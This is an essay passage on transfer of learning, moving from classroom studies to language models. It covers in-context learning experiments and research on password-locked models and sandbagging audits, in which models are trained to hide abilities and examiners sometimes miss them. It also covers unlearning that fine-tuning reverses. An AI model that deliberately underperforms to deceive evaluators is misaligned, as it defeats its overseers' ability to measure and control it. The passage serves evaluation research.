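In *Rethinking Transfer* (1999), John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz answered the pessimists differently, arguing that most transfer tests measure the wrong thing. In these tests, people solve a problem alone, with no chance to look anything up, ask a question or try something and revise it. Bransford and Schwartz called this "sequestered problem solving", after the practice of isolating juries from outside information. They proposed also measuring "preparation for future learning", or how well earlier experience equips people to learn something new when they have the means to learn it.

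In one study, fifth-graders and college students had to draw up a plan to protect bald eagles from extinction. Neither group's plans were good, so on this test of unaided problem solving, the college students' extra years of education seemed to have made little difference apart from better spelling. The researchers then asked each group what they would want to find out. The fifth-graders asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat, while the college students asked how eagles relate to their surroundings, such as what kind of ecosystem supports them. The college students were better prepared to learn about the problem, although nobody had taught them about eagles.

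Schwartz and Taylor Martin (2004) tested the idea directly in *Inventing to Prepare for Future Learning*. They taught ninth-graders, aged about fourteen or fifteen, how to compare scores measured on different scales. For example, if one athlete breaks a high-jump record and another breaks a long-jump record, deciding which achievement is more exceptional requires allowing for how widely the results in each event usually vary.

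Half of the pupils tried to invent their own way of making such comparisons. The other half learned a method from the teacher and practised it. Later, everyone took a test with a difficult problem of this kind near the end. For half of the pupils in each group, the test also included a worked example, earlier in the paper, that showed how to calculate a standardised score, which is the tool the difficult problem needs. The approximate results were:

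| Earlier lesson | No worked example in the test | Worked example in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to invent a method | About 30% correct | About 60% correct |
| Learned and practised a method | About 30% correct | About 30% correct |

The two lessons look equally good unless the pupils also get a worked example. Given the example, pupils who had tried to invent a method did about twice as well, while the others gained nothing from it. Children in the Illinois studies who had learned equally well could also differ on transfer problems, but here the transfer problem separated the groups only when the researchers gave the pupils the example to learn from.

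The worked example is a form of help, so the 60% does not reflect only ability the pupils already had. The pupils who invented methods mostly could not solve the difficult problem alone, so the example did not just reveal that ability. It did not supply the answer either, because the other group saw the same example and gained nothing. The most natural reading is that trying to invent a method built an understanding of what the problem was and why simple comparisons fail, which let the pupils learn the solution from a single example. However, the pupils who had only practised a method may have been tempted to use it on the new problem and ignored the example. That would also be an effect of their lesson, but a different one from lacking preparation.

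The test Bransford and Schwartz propose includes learning materials, so unlike an unaided test, it can't show what people would do without them. That was the case Detterman cared about. Their test also needs a comparison group like Schwartz and Martin's, and Ferrara's study of addition problems had no such group.

### What the meta-analyses find

Meta-analyses of transfer, which average the results of many studies, differ in what they count, and none gives a general answer to Detterman's claim.

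*Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018), the meta-analysis closest to ordinary study, combined 192 results from 122 experiments with 10,382 participants to test whether practice tests help people with questions they have not practised. In each experiment, one group practised by trying to recall the material and a comparison group saw it again, for example by rereading. Practice tests improved performance on new questions by 0.40 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 66th percentile.

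Transfer varied widely around the average. It was greatest to questions in a different format, to questions that asked people to apply or draw inferences from what they had learned, and to medical diagnoses. It was weakest for material that people had studied but not practised recalling, for worked examples, and for questions that rearranged the practised cues and answers. It also depended strongly on whether the new question had the same answer as the practised one. Someone who has practised answering "child" to "mother" will find it easier to answer "child" to "father" than to give a different answer, much as one would expect from Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements.

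Pan and Rickard also checked whether journals' preference for positive results had inflated the figure. After correcting for this, they often found no transfer in cases without the favourable conditions, which were a shared answer, more elaborate practice and good performance on the practice test. The need for good practice performance fits the LOGO studies, in which many children had not learned enough programming to transfer any of it.

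Later work on programming is more encouraging than those early LOGO studies. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2019) combined 105 studies of whether learning to program improves other skills. The average effect was 0.75 standard deviations for near transfer and 0.47 for far transfer, such as to mathematics or creative thinking. The far-transfer figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that transfer hardly ever happens. However, in some studies the comparison group had no alternative training, which tends to make any programme look more effective.

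Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies that compared pupils who tried to solve problems before a lesson with pupils who had the lesson first. Schwartz and Martin had used the problems-first order. Pupils who tried the problems first scored 0.36 standard deviations higher on understanding and transfer. The advantage appeared on tests given after both groups had been taught, as it did for the ninth-graders who had seen the worked example.

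## Examples and instructions in a prompt: recognising a task or learning it

A prompt for a language model can work like Gick and Holyoak's hint or like their fortress story. The instruction "Answer as a professional translator would" is much like the hint because it adds no knowledge of any language, whereas a grammar book pasted into the prompt adds a great deal, as the story did for the problem it helped solve.

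A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so transfer here means success on new items while the same prompt is present. For example, a model might read 16 film reviews labelled positive or negative and then label a seventeenth. To find out what the prompt contributed, researchers change one part of it at a time and check whether the model still succeeds.

### When a prompt gives the ability away

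In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define when a model's success with a prompt shows its own ability. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it with some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. For translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary. They needed the definition for experiments in which they deliberately hid abilities in models.

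Under this definition, one successful prompt shows that a model has a capability, but failed prompts can't rule it out, because someone may still find a better prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues mention a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, even though those models could have given better ones.

Many prompts both show a model what the task is and give it some of the answers. Suppose a prompt contains ten solved pairs, such as *chien* and "dog", and the test uses other words. The pairs show which two languages are involved and what an answer should look like, but they contain none of the test answers, so the prompt seems a reasonable way to check whether the model already knows French. If the prompt also contains the rule that French words ending in *-té* often have English counterparts ending in "-ty", a model that knew no French could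 translate *qualité* but not *maison*. An examiner would then have to score the words covered by the rule separately from the others.

Whether a prompt appears to have revealed an ability or built it can also depend on the task. If the model has to translate whole sentences, it needs more than the dictionary. For example, *Il me manque* means "I miss him", but looking up each word gives something like "he me lacks".

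The definition has no separate category for prompts that teach. A clerk who knows no French can translate words with a dictionary straight away. He could also learn French from a good textbook, but he would have to do much of the work himself, and another clerk might learn nothing from the same book. A model that translates well after reading the textbook did not already have the ability to translate French, but it has shown that it can learn from a textbook.

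### Examples with random labels

The most common help in a prompt is a set of solved examples. Researchers call the resulting improvement "in-context learning", a term that presupposes that the model learns something.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested this by comparing prompts whose examples had correct labels with prompts whose examples had random labels, so that a positive film review might be marked "negative". The prompts usually held 16 examples. They used six language models, the largest of them GPT-3, on up to 26 sets of questions. Some questions asked the model to sort texts into categories, such as hateful or not, and others were multiple choice.

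Random labels in the examples lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice. They should have removed the whole benefit of the examples if the models had been learning which texts go with which labels.

Min and colleagues also tried making every label wrong, using two smaller models. In three of four combinations of model and type of task, the examples still gave at least 92% of the improvement from correctly labelled ones. In the fourth, the score dropped by nearly 10 points but was still better than with no examples. When a task has only two labels, 16 wrongly labelled examples consistently demonstrate the reverse task, and a model that had learned it would have got nearly everything wrong.

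Other changes to the examples did more damage.

| Change to the examples | Effect on scores |
|---|---|
| Random labels from the right set | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Unrelated sentences in place of the task's own texts | 3 to 16 points lower in three of four set-ups |
| Random English words in place of the labels | 5 to 16 points lower when the model had to produce the label itself |
| Texts without labels, or labels without texts | Close to having no examples, or worse |

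The examples apparently showed the models what sort of text to expect, which answers were allowed and how to format them. Min and colleagues concluded that the models had already learned to link happy reviews with the word "positive" in their original training, and might be ignoring the task defined by the examples. In that case the examples revealed an ability, as the instruction to whisper did for the children who could rehearse.

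The results with random labels rule out the pairings as the main source of the gain on these tasks. They don't show that models can't learn from pairings, because the tasks were familiar and the models had little need to. There were also exceptions to the averages. Random labels lowered one model's score by almost 14 points on a set of financial news sentences, and Min and colleagues cite later work by Kim and colleagues in which reversed labels lowered scores substantially. Min and colleagues also suggested that examples might not help at all if the model had not already learned the link between a task's questions and answers.

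### Labels that mean nothing

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes task recognition, in which a model works out from the examples which familiar task it faces, from task learning, in which it picks up a new link between inputs and labels. The researchers replaced the labels with arbitrary symbols to see whether models could learn from the pairings when they had to.

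Their experiment compared three conditions on 16 classification tasks, using three families of models. The first condition used correct labels, and the second used random labels, so that the examples could only help a model recognise the task. The third replaced the labels with digits or letters, so that 0 might mean a positive review and 1 a negative one, and its prompt contained no instructions. Because models tended to associate 0 with "negative" anyway, the researchers randomly reassigned the symbols for each test item. A model could then do well only by using the pairings in the examples.

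With random labels, scores stayed roughly flat regardless of model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models did worse than with random labels, but scores rose with model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with the correct labels. The largest LLaMA model also improved, but still did worse with symbols than with the correct labels.

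Larger models can therefore use the pairings, but they may still learn very little from them. A model that reads happy reviews marked 0 and unhappy ones marked 1 has to find out which symbol goes with which mood, and there are only two possibilities. It could have learned to tell happy reviews from unhappy ones before it saw the prompt. With six topics and six symbols there are 720 possible assignments, so the model has more to learn from the examples, but it may still be naming categories it already had. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning might be an advanced form of recognition. Symbols also helped less on a harder task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where models relied more on their earlier training.

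A better test needs categories that the model can't already have. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) included such a test in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* and found that large enough models could do linear classification with labels such as "foo" and "bar". Each item is a list of numbers, and its label depends on whether a weighted sum of them is above some threshold. The models couldn't have learned the chosen weights in training, so the examples must have supplied that information.

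The difference between recognising a task and learning it is partly a matter of degree. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) proved in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* that if a model's training data is a mixture of many hidden tasks, a modest number of examples can be enough for it to do one of them well. They describe this as identifying a task more than learning it. But when the mixture includes a huge range of possible tasks, such as every way of weighting a list of numbers, identifying the right one requires much of what we would normally call learning.

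There is some evidence that the distinction also exists inside the models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) examined attention heads, small components that carry information from one part of a text to another. It found that one group, the recognition heads, moves the model's internal state towards the region for the task at hand, and another, the learning heads, turns it towards the correct label within that region. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities competed during training. However, the learning heads themselves come from training, so a prompt can use them but can't create them.

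### Reversed labels

Reversed labels make the examples contradict what the model learned in training. Wei and colleagues found that small models kept calling happy reviews positive, while large models could follow the reversed labels. However, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models usually did significantly worse with reversed labels than with normal ones, even with the largest number of examples tested.

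Those models are now several generations old, and more recent experiments on small models disagree. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), models that saw reversed labels on film reviews matched those labels only 52 or 53% of the time. That is about chance for two labels, so the examples had disrupted the old task without teaching the new one. But in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), models with only about 1.2 billion weights did learn consistently reversed labels on some tasks, such as calling hateful texts "non-hate", so size alone does not determine whether a model can learn them. Neither experiment shows what the largest models of 2026 would do, and a capable model might work out the reversal by reasoning.

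### Translating Kalamang from one grammar book

In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues asked whether a language model could translate between English and Kalamang, a Papuan language that linguists had only recently documented, using a grammar book in the prompt. The models' training data could have contained almost no Kalamang. As in the dictionary case, but on a much larger scale, the prompt clearly provides knowledge of the language, and the open question is which part of that knowledge the model uses.

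The book has about 500 pages and contains both explanations of grammar and more than a thousand Kalamang sentences with English translations. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* They gave different parts of the book to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that could read the whole book at once, and tested it on 100 sentences. The scores below measure how much the letters and words in its translations overlap with those in correct ones, from 0 to 100.

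| Material in the prompt | Length in words, roughly | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The book's explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| The book's translated examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| The whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| A few of its sentences, chosen to resemble the test sentence | 800 | 38.9 | 33.4 |

The translated examples did as well as the whole book for translation into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book led by 3.6 points, but its lead shrank to 0.7 when the researchers tidied the examples and added word-by-word annotations. About 800 well-chosen words did better than the whole book into Kalamang and nearly as well into English.

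The best predictor of the score was how many of the words in the test sentences appeared in the prompt. The prompt's length did not predict the score. Singley and Anderson found something similar with text editors, where the number of shared steps predicted the saving. The overlap in words may also explain why the explanations helped somewhat on their own, since it is hard to discuss a language's grammar without quoting its words.

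The score with no materials shows that the model knew almost no Kalamang, so the prompt did not reveal knowledge of the language. The prompt supplied words and sentences, and the model brought a skill at matching new sentences to old ones. Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that it learned to translate from the explanations. The children in Judd's dart experiment could use an explanation of refraction at a new depth, but the model apparently did not use the explanations it was given.

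This conclusion calls for caution. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model from 2024, may have failed to find the relevant rule in 100,000 words. Translation may also be a poor test of grammar. When the researchers asked which of two Kalamang sentences had its words in the original order, the model did best with the translated examples plus a long list of grammatical features, such as word-order rules, from a standard database. Adding the list improved accuracy by up to 3 points over the examples alone. This gain is small, but it suggests that a model can use grammar in a more convenient form.

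*Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) points out another weakness of translation into English as a test. A model that knows English well can build a sensible sentence from the meanings of a few words, so its success is weak evidence of its grasp of the other language.

### Later work on rules, words and examples

A grammar rule in the prompt can sometimes change a translation. In *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a model given a short grammar excerpt translated a Manchu phrase as "go to the water". Given a longer excerpt, which included the rule that a certain ending can mark a means of travel, it produced the correct "go by water". Overall, though, dictionary entries helped the models more than grammar did.

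A model may have read more of a real language than researchers suppose. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, addressed this by enciphering French and Latin to make artificial languages whose words no model had seen. They could then supply a dictionary and add grammar passages with or without translated examples. They found that models could learn something from the grammar passages alone, though this ability was limited for complex grammar. But the cipher may leave the structure of French intact, so a model might still recognise its grammar and use what it already knows.

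Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) returned to Kalamang in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation* and trained models to make better use of such materials. They had two small models practise on eleven other languages and dialects, using prompts that contained dictionary entries, translated sentences and, where available, grammar passages. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model's own answers more or less likely according to a reward, in this case similarity to the correct translation. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on the correct translations.

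Fine-tuning on correct translations worked better than reinforcement learning on the varieties of Romansh, a language of Switzerland, that were used in training. One model scored 60 after fine-tuning and 52 after reinforcement learning. On five unrelated languages not used in training, with the same kinds of materials in the prompt, reinforcement learning raised the average score from 18 to 27, and fine-tuning lowered it to 9. An examiner who tested only the practised languages would have picked the wrong method for new ones, just as a test on ordinary parallelograms could not tell Wertheimer's two groups of pupils apart.

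The researchers then repeated the reinforcement learning, leaving one component out of both the practice and the test prompts. These are the scores on Kalamang, which none of the training included.

| Materials in the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, sentences and grammar | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No sentences | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
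| Nothing | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Grammar again mattered least. The scores are not comparable with those of Aycock and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and a slightly different measure, but the order of importance is similar. Grammar may have mattered least partly because each prompt contained at most two grammar passages, which a program chose because they shared strings of letters with the test sentence. Matching letters is good for finding similar sentences but often misses the relevant grammar rule.

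A fluent answer can be misleading. One Kalamang sentence means "Rustam wanted to bathe but he felt cold." Without materials, the model trained by reinforcement learning translated it as "Rustam sees and hears the sound", which is good English but gets only the name right. With materials, it produced "Rustam wants to wash and he feels cold."

The training didn't put Kalamang into the weights, so it must have improved the model's use of whatever was in the prompt. The model already had some of that skill. A model that practised without materials in its prompts scored 28 on translation into Kalamang when it first received them in the test, while one that had practised with them scored 35. The same prompt can therefore lead to quite different results in models that know equally little about the language, and calling the prompt reasonable or unreasonable doesn't capture this difference.

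### New knowledge for stronger models

Small models and one rare language are a narrow basis for conclusions about what a prompt can teach. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models of 2025 on 1,899 tasks that depend on information in the prompt. Experts invented some of this information, such as the legal system of a fictional country, created some by altering real facts, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. A model had to decide a case under the invented law, for example, or follow an unfamiliar manual.

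With the material, the models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. As a control, the researchers gave a model the tasks without the material. It solved fewer than 1%, so prior knowledge of the content explains almost none of the success.

These figures make the models look worse at using new information than they were. A task counted as solved only if the answer met all its requirements, which averaged about 17 per task. A model that met each requirement 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 24% of tasks with 17 requirements. Some requirements concerned the format of the answer, and more than a third of GPT-5.1's failures included a formatting error. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

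Dou and colleagues say that the knowledge in these tasks is new to the model but that the model already has the ability to reason with it. Their control supports the claim about knowledge. The claim about reasoning is harder to check, because a fictional legal system resembles real ones, and a model trained on many court judgments can already apply a statute to a case. The models did worst, at 11.8% on average, when they had to work out a pattern from data or operate in a simulated environment, where the prompt did not state the rule. Models have the most to learn from examples in tasks of this kind. But these prompts were also the longest on average, and every model for which the researchers report the trend did worse as prompts grew longer, so the low score may partly reflect difficulty keeping track of the material.

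## Password-locked models and unseen facts: tests where the answer is known

We can check the result of a transfer test only if we know in some other way what the learner could do before the help. Nobody knew this about Gelman's five-year-olds. Researchers can know it about language models by hiding a skill in a model on purpose and seeing whether a test detects it, or by testing the model on facts that its training could not have taught.

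### Hiding a skill behind a password

Greenblatt and colleagues hid skills by fine-tuning capable models to give good answers to problems that came with a password and to imitate a weaker model on problems that didn't. The weaker model usually had about one billion weights instead of seven billion. The finished model does well with the password and badly without it. The password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. The researchers also trained the model to give weak answers after decoys such as "Swordfish are the best fish", so that only the real password would bring out good answers.

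An ordinary examiner would see only the score such a model gets without the password. The score with the password shows what the model can do, because the password contains nothing about programming or mathematics that could account for the difference. In earlier experiments, a little fine-tuning often restored behaviour that a model seemed to have lost, but it wasn't always clear whether the training had brought the behaviour back or taught it again.

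Greenblatt and colleagues then tried to recover the hidden performance as an examiner without the password would. They fine-tuned each locked model on demonstrations, which are problems paired with good solutions, and measured how much of the performance returned.

| Task | Demonstrations that recovered most of the hidden performance | Best result compared with the password score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs | Often one | Close |
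| Mathematics problems | Often one | Close |
| Explaining what is wrong with a program | Often one | Well below |
| Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | A few hundred | Close |

On the first three tasks, 512 demonstrations did little better than four. The researchers suggest that the multiple-choice questions needed more because each demonstration is a single letter, which gives the model less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise. The model that explained faults in programs fell short of the password score because it could not imitate the demonstrations well, but it came very close when the researchers used explanations from the original strong model instead.

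The programming test had more than 700 problems. One solved problem can't contain the methods for all of them, so the demonstration must have revealed a skill the model already had. Another result also supports this: fine-tuning on a few of the weak model's own answers slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. Those answers were no better than the ones the locked model was already giving, so the model had nothing to learn from them, and the training probably just disturbed the lock. The effect was much too small to explain the main results.

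Poorer help gave less accurate estimates of the locked models' abilities. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their password scores. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the programming skill but did worse on mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. An examiner who relied on that method would have underestimated the model's mathematical ability.

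### How far the recovery spread

The researchers next tested transfer by taking all 512 demonstrations from one part of a task. For mathematics, they used one topic or difficulty level, and for the multiple-choice questions, they used one group of subjects. They also locked a single model on both programming and mathematics and gave it demonstrations of only one. In most cases, performance on the untrained parts recovered about as much as when the demonstrations came from the whole range, though on the multiple-choice questions this varied by subject.

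The recovery spread even when each subject had its own password, which is more surprising because the model had learned to treat one subject's password as useless in another. These locks were less secure, however. Models with several passwords did better without a password, and worse with one, than models with a single password.

The recovery could spread this widely because the skills all failed for the same reason. A model that has learned to give weak answers everywhere needs to unlearn only that one habit, so recovery across many skills doesn't show that the skills are otherwise related.

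*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a case that fits this explanation. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations ran a game in which one team built five models and another tried to identify the ones hiding abilities. One locked model, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. After training on one demonstration of a difficult science question, its score rose by 17% on computer-security puzzles and by 41%, to 100%, at noughts and crosses. Another, Oak, underperformed only on the security puzzles. Training Oak on a demonstration from a set of reasoning problems raised its score on those problems by 7% but had no effect on the security puzzles. The second team had not had time to train the models on the security puzzles themselves, so it judged that Oak was not hiding anything.

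An examiner who sees a gain on one task but not on another might conclude that the model lacks the second skill, when in fact that skill is locked separately.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested whether a model would be easier to unlock with demonstrations from a subject left out of the locking, since nobody had trained it to fail there. The lock had transferred to that subject, so the model gave weak answers there too. They call the method not very effective, though in their comparison it needed about as many demonstrations as usual, so it offered no advantage but did no worse.

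### Thin locks and deeper ones

All these locks came from fine-tuning an already trained model, which may make them unusually easy to remove. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning usually left the original skill in place and added a small change on top, which they called a wrapper.

In one of their experiments, a small model first learned to count how often the letter *a* appears in a string, among other tasks. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count the letter *b*, using strings that always had exactly one more *b* than *a*, so it could get every answer right by counting the *a*s and adding one. Several kinds of evidence suggest that it did something like this. It gave wrong answers on strings that broke the pattern, and the researchers could still read the number of *a*s from its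 internal states. When they had fine-tuned it gently, deleting 5 to 15 of its neurons (the small units that do the computing) restored much of its ability to count *a*s.

A lock may be only a thin layer over abilities the model still has, which would explain why one demonstration can undo it. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore built a toy task in which they could lock a model from the start of its training. The model had to apply two functions in turn to a row of four digits. For example, the first function turns 1618 into 0907, and the second turns 0907 into 0079. There were 32 functions, and without the password the model learned to leave the digits unchanged for 16 of them. Some models learned all the functions first and acquired the lock later through fine-tuning, while others had the lock from the start of training.

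The models locked from the beginning needed two to four times as much data to unlock to the same extent, possibly because they had never used the 16 functions without a password and so had no earlier, unlocked behaviour to return to. Models fine-tuned on more locking data were also harder to unlock. Even the most resistant models eventually recovered with few demonstrations, but these were tiny models with 18 million weights.

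In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) made the locks tougher in a different way, by adapting circuit-breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal states on chosen inputs. Well-designed prompts could still bring out these models' hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning could bring it out on programming. An examiner who tried only prompts would have wrongly reported that the models could not program.

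These experiments show that a little fine-tuning can reveal a hidden skill, often in areas the demonstrations did not cover, and that it works when other methods fail. They are less informative about skills that go unused for natural reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models to do the tasks especially well before hiding the skill, so the good answers may have been easier to elicit than they would be in an ordinary model. An ordinary model's failures might also depend on much more complicated features of the context than the presence of a password.

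### The model that never had the skill

Password-locked models show how often a hidden skill comes back. An examiner also needs to know how often a skill the model never had would seem to come back in the same way, which these models can't show.

Suppose 95% of models with a hidden skill improve widely after a few demonstrations, and models with and without the skill are equally common. If only 10% of the models without the skill improve as widely, a model that improves has a 90% chance of having had the skill already. If 60% of them do, the chance is only 61%. Greenblatt and colleagues' results support a high rate of improvement for models with the skill, but their main experiments don't measure the rate for models without it.

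The second figure would come from giving the same training to a model that never had the skill. Taylor and colleagues included models that had not been locked, and some of those improved too. One gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions after a single demonstration. Another gained 10 points on a set of reasoning problems, and gained just as much when its one demonstration was a programming task. So even a gain on a task quite different from the demonstration does not prove that someone has locked the model.

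The main training of these models presumably included science and reasoning problems throughout, though, so they did not lack the skills. They may have had some ability they weren't using, as nearly all models do. The same may be true of Oak. One demonstration would have raised its score on the security puzzles by about 35 points, but the password raised it by only 13. Removing the lock doesn't explain the other 22 or so points, which must be either further unused ability or something the demonstration taught.

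Most of the models reached nearly 100% on noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the training supplied the answer. The opponent always played the same moves, so a model could win every game by copying the moves it had seen. Cedar had improved on other tasks after most kinds of demonstration, but a demonstration of noughts and crosses barely improved its results on those tasks.

Jain and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison. They trained small models to write children's stories with particular features, including plot twists, then fine-tuned the models to stop writing twists, and finally trained them on stories with twists again. They gave the same final training to a model whose original data had contained no stories with twists. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist, as judged by another language model. Of six attempts to remove the skill, it includes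 the two that reduced twists to the level of the model that had never learned to write them.

| Training steps on stories with twists | Skill removed, first model | Skill removed, second model | Skill never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% | 81% |

An examiner counting twists could not have told the three models apart before the final training or after 3,000 steps. Only their speed of learning distinguished them, so fast learning is informative only if the examiner knows how quickly a model without the skill would learn it.

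Even the difference in speed is less certain than it looks. Almost all the percentages the researchers report are multiples of 6.25, as they would be if each came from 16 stories. If so, 56% against 31% is nine stories against five, which could easily be chance. The pattern is more convincing across all six models that had lost the skill, because each wrote more twists than the comparison model after both 30 and 300 steps.

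In a larger study, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), researchers removed nearly all text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with seven billion weights. Of the Rust programs this model wrote, 17.6% compiled, meaning the computer accepted them as valid code, compared with 44.7% for a model trained on everything. The researchers then trained both models further on unfiltered data. After 500 million more tokens (words or pieces of words), the figures were 37.4% and 41.1%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

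The filtered model had therefore almost caught up. It had also read only 13% to 28% as much Rust as the other model when the two predicted Rust text equally well, presumably because it could draw on what it had learned from other programming languages. An examiner who didn't know about the filtering might mistake this near-complete recovery on a small amount of Rust for the return of a hidden skill.

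Two details make the case less alarming for the examiner. About 259,000 tokens of Rust had slipped through the filter, so the skill was nearly absent, not wholly absent. The 500 million tokens of ordinary data also contained, by proportion, about 1.1 million tokens of Rust, which is far more than a handful of demonstrations. The result shows how quickly a model can learn a skill when it has related ones, but not that one solved problem would be enough to teach it.

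No one has yet settled the question by giving one to four demonstrations both to large models that lack a skill and to otherwise identical models that have the skill locked behind a password.

### Facts that no other fact can teach

The second kind of test doesn't need a model that lacks the skill, because it uses questions whose answers the training could not have taught, such as arbitrary facts. If a friend tells you the phone numbers of ten neighbours, you still can't work out the eleventh, so if you recite it correctly, you must have come across it before.

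Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi applied this to a language model in *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026). Their facts came from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary that gives every term a numerical identifier, such as GO:0005739 for "mitochondrion". They fine-tuned a model with eight billion weights on 400 pairs of terms and identifiers and withheld another 400. The model already knew 21 of the withheld pairs. Of the other 379, it got only 22 (5.8%) right at any time during 20 passes through the training data.

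Before the training, the researchers looked for facts that the model half knew. They had it answer each question 50 times with some randomness in its choice of words, and counted a fact as latent knowledge if at least one answer was right. About 40 of the 379 pairs met this standard, and they accounted for most of the gains. Adjusted for other factors, such as how often the identifier appears in medical articles, the rate at which these pairs became correct was about 14 times that of the rest (margin of error 4 to 43 times). The 338 pairs with no sign of latent knowledge hardly improved.

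Luck can't explain the 22. If the model had guessed at random among the ontology's 39,354 identifiers for each of the 379 pairs after each of the 20 passes, it would have made 7,580 guesses and got about 0.2 of them right on average.

Training on a fact directly had a very different effect. In a parallel experiment with 800 terms for signs of disease, the model went from 2.8% correct to 71.9%. It learned the half-known terms after about three passes on average and most of the others after about eleven. So the training built new knowledge of the facts it contained, but mostly revealed existing knowledge of the facts it left out.

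Some of the 22 gains may be fluctuations in the model's answers, and the net gain on withheld facts may have been small. The researchers counted a pair as acquired if the model got it right after any one of the 20 passes, which gave a half-known fact 20 chances to be answered correctly. Of the 43 pairs the model knew at the start, it also got 24 wrong at least once. At least 12 of those 24 must have been among the 21 that the researchers withheld, because the withheld pairs fared worse.

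The test for latent knowledge is also imperfect. If a model gives the right answer one time in a hundred, 50 attempts will miss it 61% of the time. The identifiers may not be completely arbitrary, either. The number for "nucleus", GO:0005634, begins with the same four digits as the number for "mitochondrion", another part of the cell. If the ontology's curators tended to number related terms together, a model could use the trained pairs to narrow its guesses. The lack of improvement among the 338 pairs suggests the model gained little from this.

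### The same test for knowledge that a model should have forgotten

Researchers have also used isolated facts to test "unlearning", which is training meant to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines success exactly. Suppose the fact to remove is that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. If a method has removed it, the model's weights should be no different, on average, from what they would have been if the true answer had been 1949. In information theory terms, the weights and the answer should have zero mutual information, so knowing one would not help you predict the other.

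Nobody can test this directly, because it would require a world in which the answer was different. Deeb and Roger instead have the model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on four-fifths of them, and test it on the remaining fifth. In each run the model relearned 628 facts and answered questions on 157 others. One set consisted of major twentieth-century events and their years.

After retraining, the models reached at least 88% of the original model's accuracy on the facts they had not relearned. The unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge, and retraining on other facts revealed it.

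The 88% slightly overstates the recovery because a model can guess, but correcting for this does not change the conclusion. On questions with four options, a model that knew nothing would still score 25%. If the original model scored 80%, the retrained model would score about 70%, which is 83% of the way from guessing to the original score.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, describe a more striking case from another group. A model that had supposedly unlearned hazardous biology scored 29.9% on questions about it, then 62.4% after fine-tuning on only five examples of other material. Its original score was 64.4%.

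This reasoning works only if the facts are independent. As Deeb and Roger note, training on one set should not help a model that never learned either. Feng and colleagues checked this condition for a popular set of questions about 200 invented authors. They used a model that predated the invented authors, so it could not have known anything about them. After they fine-tuned it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions, it did significantly better on others.

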